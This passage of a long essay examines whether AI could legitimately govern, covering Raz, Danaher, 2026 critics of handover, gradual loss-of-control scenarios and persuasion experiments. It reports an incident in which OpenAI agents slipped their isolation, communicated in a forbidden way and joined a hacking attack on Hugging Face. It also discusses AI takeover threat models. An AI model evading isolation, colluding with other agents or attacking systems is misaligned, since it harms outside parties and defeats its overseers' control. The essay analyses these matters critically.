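The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory more favourable to a superior AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed the "service conception" of authority, which holds that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. On this view, a directive normally binds a person if following it helps her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. For example, a hospital pharmacist wants to keep her patients safe. If she will harm fewer of them by obeying the medicines regulator than by working out safe doses herself, the regulator has authority over her on dosing.

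Raz added that such a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose a farmer must decide a hundred times whether to spray a field. On his own he is right 70 times, while an assistant is right 95 times. He gets 95 right if he always follows the assistant, but only 70 if he overrules it whenever they disagree. He can do better than 95 only if he can tell when the assistant is wrong.

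Raz's account of authority doesn't require an election, or even consent. He did think that authority varies by person and subject, so the government's rules on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist. But if an AI is better than everyone at everything, its directives would seem to bind everyone on every subject.

A second condition, which Raz spelled out in a 2006 article, prevents this. An authority is legitimate only in matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI may be better than any couple at predicting which marriages will last, but that doesn't give it authority over whom people marry. The same is true of religion, friendship and careers. Raz also held that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions, which would exclude an AI whose alignment nobody could verify.

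It is harder to say whether the direction of a society is one of these protected matters. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* traces the word "autonomy" to a Greek city's ability to give itself its own laws. Kant later made it the foundation of individual dignity. But a city's self-rule differs from a person's. A woman can decide whom she marries, but as one voter among fifty million she decides almost nothing about how her country is run. If an AI took over the tax system, she would lose very little personal control, and the loss would fall mainly on citizens as a group.

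Raz's condition therefore protects some public decisions better than others. Decisions about a country's official language, the place of religion in its schools and how much countryside it keeps all express what its people want to be, and it seems important that they make these decisions themselves. That reason doesn't apply to setting next month's interest rate. This is roughly Sætra's division between goals and means, and people will disagree about where the line falls. If the AI is also better at drawing the line, it seems that under Raz's first condition it should do that too. People could avoid this only by insisting on drawing the line themselves, even if they sometimes draw it badly.

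The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a more basic objection, similar to Estlund's. A person may have excellent reasons to do whatever her financial adviser says, but the adviser has no standing to order her to do it or to punish her if she doesn't. Raz's theory explains well why a minister would often be foolish to ignore a superior AI assistant, but it explains less well why the police should make a farmer obey the assistant.

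### Decisions that people cannot follow or contest

Raz allowed people to disregard an authority's clear mistakes, and he pointed out that a clear mistake need not be large. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and gets a whole number. The error may be tiny, but anyone can see it at once, whereas a total that is wrong by several thousand may look normal until somebody redoes the sum. If nobody can follow an AI's reasoning, people could still catch its absurd decisions but would miss many of the harmful ones.

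John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, made this lack of understanding a separate objection in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). An algocracy is a government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's and holds that a legitimate public procedure must give the people it affects some chance to take part in it and understand it. Algorithms increasingly reduce both, he argues, so they threaten the legitimacy of government even when their results are good.

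He separated two reasons why people may not understand a decision, secrecy and complexity. Suppose the imaginary ministry of agriculture refuses a farmer's subsidy on the assistant's recommendation. If the ministry knows the grounds and keeps them secret, a court can order it to publish them. But if the grounds are a pattern across thousands of measurements, the farmer won't understand the decision even after the ministry publishes everything.

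Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would give up real benefits, and the systems were already spreading. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by requiring human review, improving human mental abilities or forming partnerships between people and machines. He doubted that any of these would be enough. Human reviewers, for example, can't properly check reasoning they can't follow. He concluded pessimistically that societies might be building procedures that would leave people less and less room to take part.

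The systems he had in mind produced scores and rankings. An assistant can also explain a decision in the farmer's own language and answer as many questions as he has. That would be a great improvement on most government letters, provided the explanation gives the real grounds for the decision and not just a plausible story. The farmer also needs to be able to appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

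A defender of AI rule could reply that existing governments also fail Danaher's standard, since few citizens can follow a tax code or a central bank's forecasts. But in a working democracy, some people outside the government can. An opposition economist can find a mistake in a budget, and a farmer's lawyer can read the regulations. Legitimacy may require only that enough independent people can understand and challenge a decision. Government by today's assistants could perhaps meet that requirement, but no government could in Christiano's 2021 story, where only other machines can assess what the machines are doing.

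### What institutions lose when argument is automated

Courts, universities and newspapers also train the people who can later criticise their decisions. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, fear in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI will weaken this training. They believe that institutions can change without losing people's trust because their members take intellectual risks, challenge one another and answer for what they do. They argue that AI systems undermine these habits. People lose expertise when they stop practising what the machine does for them. They deliberate less, because an answer arrives before anybody has had to argue for it. They also become isolated as they consult a machine when they would once have asked a colleague.

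Even an accurate AI might not replace everything people contribute to the law. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissented. His dissent changed nothing at the time, but lawyers kept citing it, and in 1954 the Court ruled against segregation in schools. An AI assistant could have written an equally good dissent on request, but it would not have supplied a judge who put his name to an unpopular opinion, or the campaigners who spent half a century trying to make it law.

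Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is more than their argument supports. They reason mostly from what the systems encourage people to do, and institutions can counter that encouragement. A university, for example, can require its students to argue first and consult the AI later. Experiments would also have to test whether professionals lose their skills. But their argument doesn't depend on anyone handing control to AI, or on AI making bad decisions. If a city council adopts the right plan for the ring road within a minute, the councillors may never discover that they disagree about what the city centre is for. They will then be less prepared to notice when a later plan is wrong.

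### Three critics of handover in 2026

Three writers brought such objections to a wider public in the autumn of 2026. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture in October. On November 18, OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Ruxandra Teslo's "Handing over humanity" had appeared a week earlier. Jack Despain Zhou, who describes himself as neither a specialist nor an expert, published *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) on November 25. He wrote it because his daughter was about to be born and he didn't want somebody else to design her future.

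All three combine claims about consent, human purpose and inevitability. These claims are independent, and the evidence for each differs.

#### Consent

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. People would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Zhou says "I do not consent" to such a handover.

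Zhou also argues that no AI could act for everyone. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of conflicting wishes, so he thinks humanity has no single will for an AI to follow. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou writes that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

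This is a good objection to the compromise that Bentham's Bulldog proposed, in which an AI acts as though a parliament of people's considered moral views had instructed it. A party with 20% of the seats in a real parliament can campaign to win more, but under this arrangement the 20% could only hope that the AI came to agree with them. However, the objection applies only to making the arrangement permanent, and Zhou sometimes claims more. He objects that an AI could not reconcile everybody's wishes, but no existing government does that either. He also writes that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first. That is a sensible assumption about politicians, but it may not be true of an AI designed to have no such interests.

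In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), an August post that launched his team's blog, Ball shares the fear of Kulveit and colleagues that rulers with enough machines would no longer have to bargain with the public for its consent. He concludes from this that no amount of growth or scientific discovery would justify losing individual autonomy in the long run.

Ball wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change until they seem alien to people today. He thinks any important AI action that affects bystanders' safety or property should be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control. He opposes spreading power as widely as possible, because any malicious individual might then be able to harm millions, and he notes that the American founders preferred to balance powerful bodies against one another. It is hard to decide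 what counts as human control. If Altman put an AI in charge of OpenAI, the company would still have human directors, but it would meet Ball's standard only if they could understand the AI's decisions and overrule them.

#### Purpose

A vote could in principle settle whether people consent to AI rule, but it couldn't give them anything to do. Teslo writes that those who expect machines to replace human labour have almost no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another. Mowshowitz reports that she has also said AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth, because it is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce human agency. He also quotes an article in which Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make humans "like pet Labradors".

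Zhou thinks the loss has already begun. He sat through a presentation whose slides Claude had obviously written. A friend asked Claude to improve the record for completing the video game *Pokémon Blue* with software assistance, and after a couple of days of prompts he held the record, though he had never attempted one before. Zhou is proud that Claude can often identify him from ten or twelve messages, because it means he has his own style. But he hears the same Claude-like voice in more and more of what other people publish. He accepts that language models can make real art and admires some people who use them that way, but he complains that most users end up sounding alike.

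These worries deserve an answer, but they have little to do with who governs. People might feel useless in a perfectly democratic country where machines do all the work, while people in Banks's Culture have friends, hobbies and adventures even though Minds decide nearly everything. People can also find purpose in things machines do better, as marathon runners already do. The loss of purpose is a direct argument against AI rule only if you think, as Aristotle did, that taking part in government is itself part of a good life. Many people who never vote or attend a political meeting evidently don't feel that way, although they might if they lost the option.

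#### Inevitability

Ball told his Harvard audience that the consensus exists because people share the intuition that AI rule is inevitable. He said he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of its institutional future and that people should use AI to expand their own abilities. Teslo noticed the same fatalism in the AI builder she met, and has said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

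Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. If someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence about the speed of the process but much weaker evidence about where it ends, and Ball himself warned in an August post that states may soon be able to use force without soldiers. He also admitted in the lecture that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by humans, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to go.

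Even if a handover to AI were certain, that would not make it legitimate, just as an army that is sure to conquer its neighbour may still have no right to govern it. But asking about legitimacy would be less useful, since there is little point in forbidding what nobody can prevent. This is why Mowshowitz keeps asking opponents of handover for a stable alternative. Ball offers principles in his August post but says his team has many more questions than answers. Still, a handover depends on choices by companies, ministers and voters, and if they all think refusal is pointless, that belief will help bring it about.

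### If a population voted for AI rule

All these critics object mainly to the lack of consent, so the hardest case for them is a country whose people vote for AI rule. No country is close to such a vote. Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public, though about half of the Europeans in a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University liked the idea of giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. Opinion could change if AI governed a few cities very well. Suppose that 70% of a country's voters approve a permanent handover after an honest campaign.

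The campaign would have to be honest, because a large majority proves little by itself. In December 1851, about 92% of French voters approved Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's seizure of power weeks earlier, but he had already closed opposition newspapers and imprisoned many opponents. In a vote on AI rule, many citizens would probably ask an AI assistant for advice, and the company that made the assistant might also have made the AI on the ballot.

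If 70% of voters chose in a fair vote to hand power permanently to an AI, the other 30% would still have refused. The losers of an ordinary election have good reason to accept the result, because they took part as equals and can try again in a few years. After a permanent handover they couldn't try again, so they would have much less reason to accept it. The handover would also use the authority of a democratic vote to abolish democratic voting. John Stuart Mill objected to a similar use of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that a person can't freely sell himself into slavery, since he would give up the very thing that justifies letting him choose. Mill was discussing one man's decision about himself, whereas the 70% would also be deciding for the other 30%, so his argument is relevant here even though a handover to a kind AI would be nothing like slavery in its effects.

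Countries already make decisions that are very hard to reverse. In 1990 East Germany's elected parliament voted to join the Federal Republic, and the country ceased to exist. But its citizens could still vote for the government of the larger state, whereas citizens who permanently handed power to an AI would have nobody to elect.

#### Later generations

If the voting age is 18, then fifty years after a vote to put AI in charge, nobody under 68 will have taken part in it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because they are born free. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that a majority of the adults then living would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

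Madison replied that laws that kept expiring would make property and government insecure. He also thought the living owe something to the dead, whose improvements they enjoy. A supporter of handover could say the same about children who grow up free of cancer and war because their grandparents voted to put an AI in charge. But people usually think such a gift deserves gratitude, not lifelong obedience. Madison's constitution binds people who never voted for it, and they have reason to accept it partly because they can amend it. A permanent handover would bind later generations without letting them change it.

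#### A grant that voters can take back

The obvious remedy is to let voters change their minds. Liechtenstein has tried something similar with a human ruler. In 2003 about 64% of its voters approved a constitution that gave the reigning prince wide powers, including a veto over laws and the right to dismiss the government. The same constitution lets citizens start a vote to abolish the monarchy. In 2012, 76% voted against limiting the prince's veto. Rule that these voters chose and can end is hard to call illegitimate, although many democrats would hate to live under it.

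An AI government on these terms would avoid much of the objection, because the minority could campaign to end it and each new generation could decide for itself. It could even satisfy Estlund, if reasonable people who distrusted the AI accepted the arrangement because they could remove it. Danaher's objection would remain, since voters who can dismiss a government may still be unable to understand or contest its decisions. So would Hartzog and Silbey's, because twenty years without political argument might leave voters badly prepared to debate whether to keep the AI in power.

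If the AI's authority lapses unless voters renew it every ten years, its supporters have to win each time. The AI would be harder to remove if its authority continued until voters ended it, because it would stay in power unless its opponents organised. Somebody other than the AI would also have to count the votes, and people would need another government ready to take over.

This remedy gives handoverists less than some of them want. A grant of power that people can really take back is delegation, however large it is, in the sense used for the mayor and her library budget. Alexander's President Claude could govern under such a grant, but his Night Watchman and his God could not. An AI that had to win a renewal vote every ten years would also have some of a politician's reasons to put off unpopular decisions. Bentham's Bulldog wanted AI to take control partly because voters might reject the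 right answers.

Liechtenstein's voters could manage without their prince, because civil servants, judges and teachers do most of the state's work. If an AI did that work and also commanded the police, voters might have little power to enforce a clause allowing them to dismiss it. Ball begins his August post with "parchment barriers", Madison's phrase for protections that exist only on paper.

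## The case that these scenarios are unlikely or badly framed

No state uses AI to do most of its work, and some critics think none will for decades because institutions adopt new technology slowly. Others accept that AI may spread fast but find steps missing in the argument that many small harms would lead to a permanent loss of control. Still others object to the whole subject because they think talk of AI rulers distracts from the people who run companies and ministries now. These objections need separate answers, since a scenario could be likely and still be harmful to dwell on.

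### Capability, power and the speed of adoption

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without becoming agents. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades and regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent.

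Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a system can do from its power to change the world around it. A program may answer questions about tax law better than anyone in the finance ministry, but it can't collect a tax until the ministry has bought it, connected it to the records and obtained legal authority to act on its results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The journalist Ezra Klein used the idea as the title of his October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

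A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. OpenAI solved that problem by changing the product, so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically. Air traffic control, by contrast, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. The drawbacks of not modernising are plain, but reform requires many bodies to act together, and governments adopting AI are in a position more like this than like that of a ChatGPT user.

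Slow adoption is a weaker objection to gradual loss of control than it first appears, because the loss can itself take years. The imaginary ministry of agriculture took fourteen years to become helpless. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Unlike AI, electricity could not give advice on decisions such as which library to close. Slow adoption does give people time to notice the decline and keep some analysts.

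Slow adoption provides less protection against a seizure of power. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They were writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a small group with exclusive access to a superhuman AI strategist would be in much the same position.

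### How these expectations have fared

The labour market has behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In their 2026 essay they cited average economic growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. This counts against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it is poor evidence about who makes decisions. People can keep their jobs while AI makes the decisions, as the minister and her last dozen analysts did in the ministry example.

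In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that the world of 2027 would look pretty much like the world of 2025. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the prediction still fits most workplaces, but not software development or AI research. *6/4*, a June 2026 newsletter, describes how models went within a year from being slightly helpful with programming to finishing hours-long tasks alone, solving open mathematical problems and showing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to such self-improvement.

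In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that the upheaval had reached their field first. He now says people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, though he isn't very worried about it and expects no laboratory milestone that suddenly puts everyone out of work. He also defends his framework only "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. This is a large qualification, because "AI 2027" describes that kind of break, and much of the dispute is now about whether one is coming. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion in AI abilities before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is high for an event that would make past technologies a poor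 guide.

The expectation about control has done worst. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could control AI without aligning it, and that this didn't seem particularly hard. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports from an independent investigation that 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a forbidden way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They present their analysis as a middle ground between the views of cybersecurity specialists and those of AI safety researchers, most of whom see an alignment crisis.

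A defender of the 2025 claim can say that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions that would have stopped the agents, and that may well be true. But control that is easy in principle protects nobody if a leading AI company fails to exercise it, and a ministry or a hospital would probably do no better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions about two skills that would be very useful to an AI seeking influence. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is narrow, since an assistant could change how millions of people vote without refuting it, as long as the new votes weren't against those people's interests.

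They also expect people's jobs to consist more and more of controlling AI. The finance chief in "A Friendly Face", who approved emails she couldn't explain, already had such a job. Whether people stay in charge therefore depends on whether they can judge what they supervise, and the speed of adoption doesn't determine whether they can.

### The missing steps between small harms and catastrophe

Like Kulveit and colleagues, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a slow catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" disasters, in which an AI abruptly takes over, with accumulative ones. In her "perfect storm" scenario, assistants manipulate people, attackers use AI against computer networks and public health, surveillance destroys trust, the economy becomes unstable, and people lose rights. None of these would end a civilisation alone, but each makes society less able to withstand the others, until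 it collapses.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what societies do when a technology hurts them. The only feedback they describe makes matters worse. In both accounts, the public is mostly passive and technology spreads in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

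Jedlička thinks people will react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A belief that machines are about to take over could instead prevent the takeover, by making people stop them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when the mere expectation of superintelligence becomes strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

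Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology, but fewer in which they won. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, both without lasting success. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy to produce different results from the loosely regulated American market.

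These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but several of Jedlička's own mechanisms could speed one up. He expects some people to become attached to AI companions, and people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it. He emphasises that early choices are hard to undo. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen whoever was in power. He shows that other futures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Kulveit and colleagues also considered revolt, and they expect automated security forces to prevent it.

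A complete account of gradual catastrophe would have to explain why corrections fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's loss of control over its institutions tends to grow by 10% a year because dependence leads to more dependence. Public resistance at full strength would shrink the loss by 15% a year, but resistance weakens in proportion to the control already lost. The country can therefore recover only if it has lost less than a third of its control. If it has lost a fifth, resistance still works at 80% of its strength and removes 12% of the loss each year, which is enough to reverse the growth. If it has lost half, resistance removes only 7.5%, and the loss keeps growing.

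If cheaper AI raises the yearly growth from 10% to 13%, the tipping point falls to about 13% of control lost (1 − 13/15). The country that had lost a fifth of its control and was recovering then begins to decline, even though its people resist as hard as before. Small harms could add up to a large one in this way, without any dramatic event.

To show that the real world works like this, someone would need evidence that dependence on AI weakens resistance, and some idea of how fast. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons but no measurements. The account would also have to show either that the decline happens in all the powerful states or that those that avoid it fall behind the others, as in Critch's story. Finally, it would have to explain why people couldn't reverse the loss later. The ministry that no longer has anyone to train new analysts is a small-scale example, but a government could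 still borrow analysts from abroad unless other countries had lost theirs too.

### Whether competing assistants would prevent rule by one

Companies in different countries build different assistants. Jedlička points out that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, and that Musk promoted Grok as "anti-woke". Jedlička expects such early choices to leave traces in later models. This variety supports the argument that no single assistant could rule a country, just as no single editor rules a country with many newspapers. A minister who distrusts one assistant can ask three others, and if they disagree, she has to think for herself. A company that slants its model also risks users noticing when they compare its answers with those of a competitor's model.

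The argument works best if the assistants make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. But developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train on other models' output. If half of each assistant's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one flaw in twenty, or fifty times as many. The minister would take their agreement as confirmation. Researchers have found that real models often err together.

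Companies also share incentives. Each earns more if people rely on its assistant for more things, so none has much reason to train a model that advises the minister to keep her analysts. Deliberate co-operation between rival assistants is a less likely danger. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can work together against instructions, but those agents all came from one developer and were working on similar tasks.

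The variety of assistants may not last, either. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them the standard. Like a standard gauge, an assistant that holds ten years of a ministry's files and correspondence would be hard to replace, even if better ones were for sale.

Even if many different assistants stayed in use, that would only prevent rule by a single one. In Critch's "production web", people lose control because many companies compete. Variety is a good defence against a secret loyalty to one chief executive, but a poor one against a society in which every minister follows some assistant or other.

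### Who benefits from talk of AI rulers

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks such scenarios already serve the people building AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, he observes that these same people give the loudest warnings. He takes their claim that nobody can stop progress to mean "you can't stop us". The warnings that AI might destroy humanity, he argues, cast its makers as reluctant guardians who need enormous investment, little regulation and control over the decisions.

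Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, people neglect the machines that already give orders. Handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers along calculated routes and monitor their breaks. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. Unions and legislators could deal with these problems now. He wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses of AI such as predictive policing, and he notes that people can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

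Other critics argue that these scenarios flatter AI companies, because a product that might conquer the world seems to be a very good one. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, criticizes journalists for accepting the industry's picture of powerful agents when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks that both the panic and the hype rest on misleading metaphors. He reports that Donald Trump urged the United Nations in September to call the technology "super intelligence" and declared that whoever wins it wins. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's more sober label, "normal technology", as conceding too much.

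The flattery charge applies better to Trump's speech than to the Hugging Face attack. Outside investigators established the scale of the attack, and their findings embarrassed OpenAI. Higgins may be right that the company gave the agents too much freedom, but that doesn't explain away what they did.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested O'Sullivan's claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, so the two subjects may still compete for it. But one of O'Sullivan's main examples, an American executive order whose strictest requirements applied to the largest models, was no longer in force when his essay appeared. Trump had revoked it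 eleven months earlier, on his first day back in office.

The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere and would like to be stopped. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei has called on the industry to "pace the frontier". The newsletter *6/4* quotes one developer saying that slowing down would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively, and adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares have no model to sell and want nobody to build superintelligence at all.

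Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's essay, because he gave up his job. A company can safely promise to slow down if everyone else does, as long as nobody arranges a joint slowdown. It would be more convincing if it supported a binding law that would delay its own next model.

But showing that the warnings are sincere answers only part of O'Sullivan's objection, which is mainly about their effects. A chief executive who honestly believes that only his company can be trusted with superintelligence may be harder to restrain than a cynic. The scenarios don't require anyone to trust him, and Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Someone who thinks Altman has too much power over ChatGPT has no reason to feel safer with a version that Altman can't control.

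## Do assistants change what people believe and know?

Researchers have tested part of Sam Altman's worry that one model might subtly convince the whole world of something. In their experiments, chatbots changed people's opinions more than professional persuaders did, but only when people set out to discuss the subject with them. An assistant that slipped its arguments into conversations about other things changed opinions very little. Assistants also affect what people know, because a growing minority get news and voting information from them, and many of the answers contain mistakes.

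### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and they rated the statement again afterwards. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards the model's assigned position, compared with people who had no such conversation. A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

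Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points when a model was trained with ten times as much computing power. Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently after the first stage were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,000 past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose among at least a dozen drafts at every turn. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so groups with much less money than OpenAI can build persuasive AI.

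In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each user, which many people fear is how assistants will persuade, added less than one point to the arguments' effect. But the models had only people's opinions, their reasons and a few facts such as age and party. An assistant with years of someone's private conversations would have far more information, and nobody has yet tested tailoring of that kind.

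The most effective instruction was to provide many facts and much evidence. It worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, and better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Across the experiments, the models that made the most checkable claims also tended to persuade the most.

The extra claims were less reliable. The newer version of GPT-4o got 78% of its claims right under other instructions, but only 62% when told to pack in information. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information made more of them without becoming more persuasive. Accuracy may fall simply because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

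If truth made little difference to persuasion, whoever instructs the model could use it to spread either knowledge or nonsense. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on almost 4,000 Americans, who each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted it than after one that debunked it. However, developers can prevent much of this harm if they want to. A simple instruction to say only accurate things greatly weakened the promotion, a later correction reversed its effect, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

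### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans in almost 19,000 conversations. People in Britain discussed one of ten policies by text message with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

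| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before their second attempt, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. None of the 275 people who competed against the AI in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

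Most of the AI's advantage came from speed, which let it say more in the time available. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did only as well as the coached debaters. The result may not carry over to speech, because nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second.

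People's sense that a conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the final experiment involved money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow prediction about persuasion, because a small gift to a children's charity hardly harms the giver. But it shows that AI's advantage over trained people extends to at least one kind of action.

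Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the same people again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared, as had the AI's effect on donations. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. Somebody who wanted to change opinion permanently would probably have to keep talking to people, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

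### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject with a model that openly argued for one side. The subtle influence that worries Altman would come from an assistant that people use for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a situation much closer to that.

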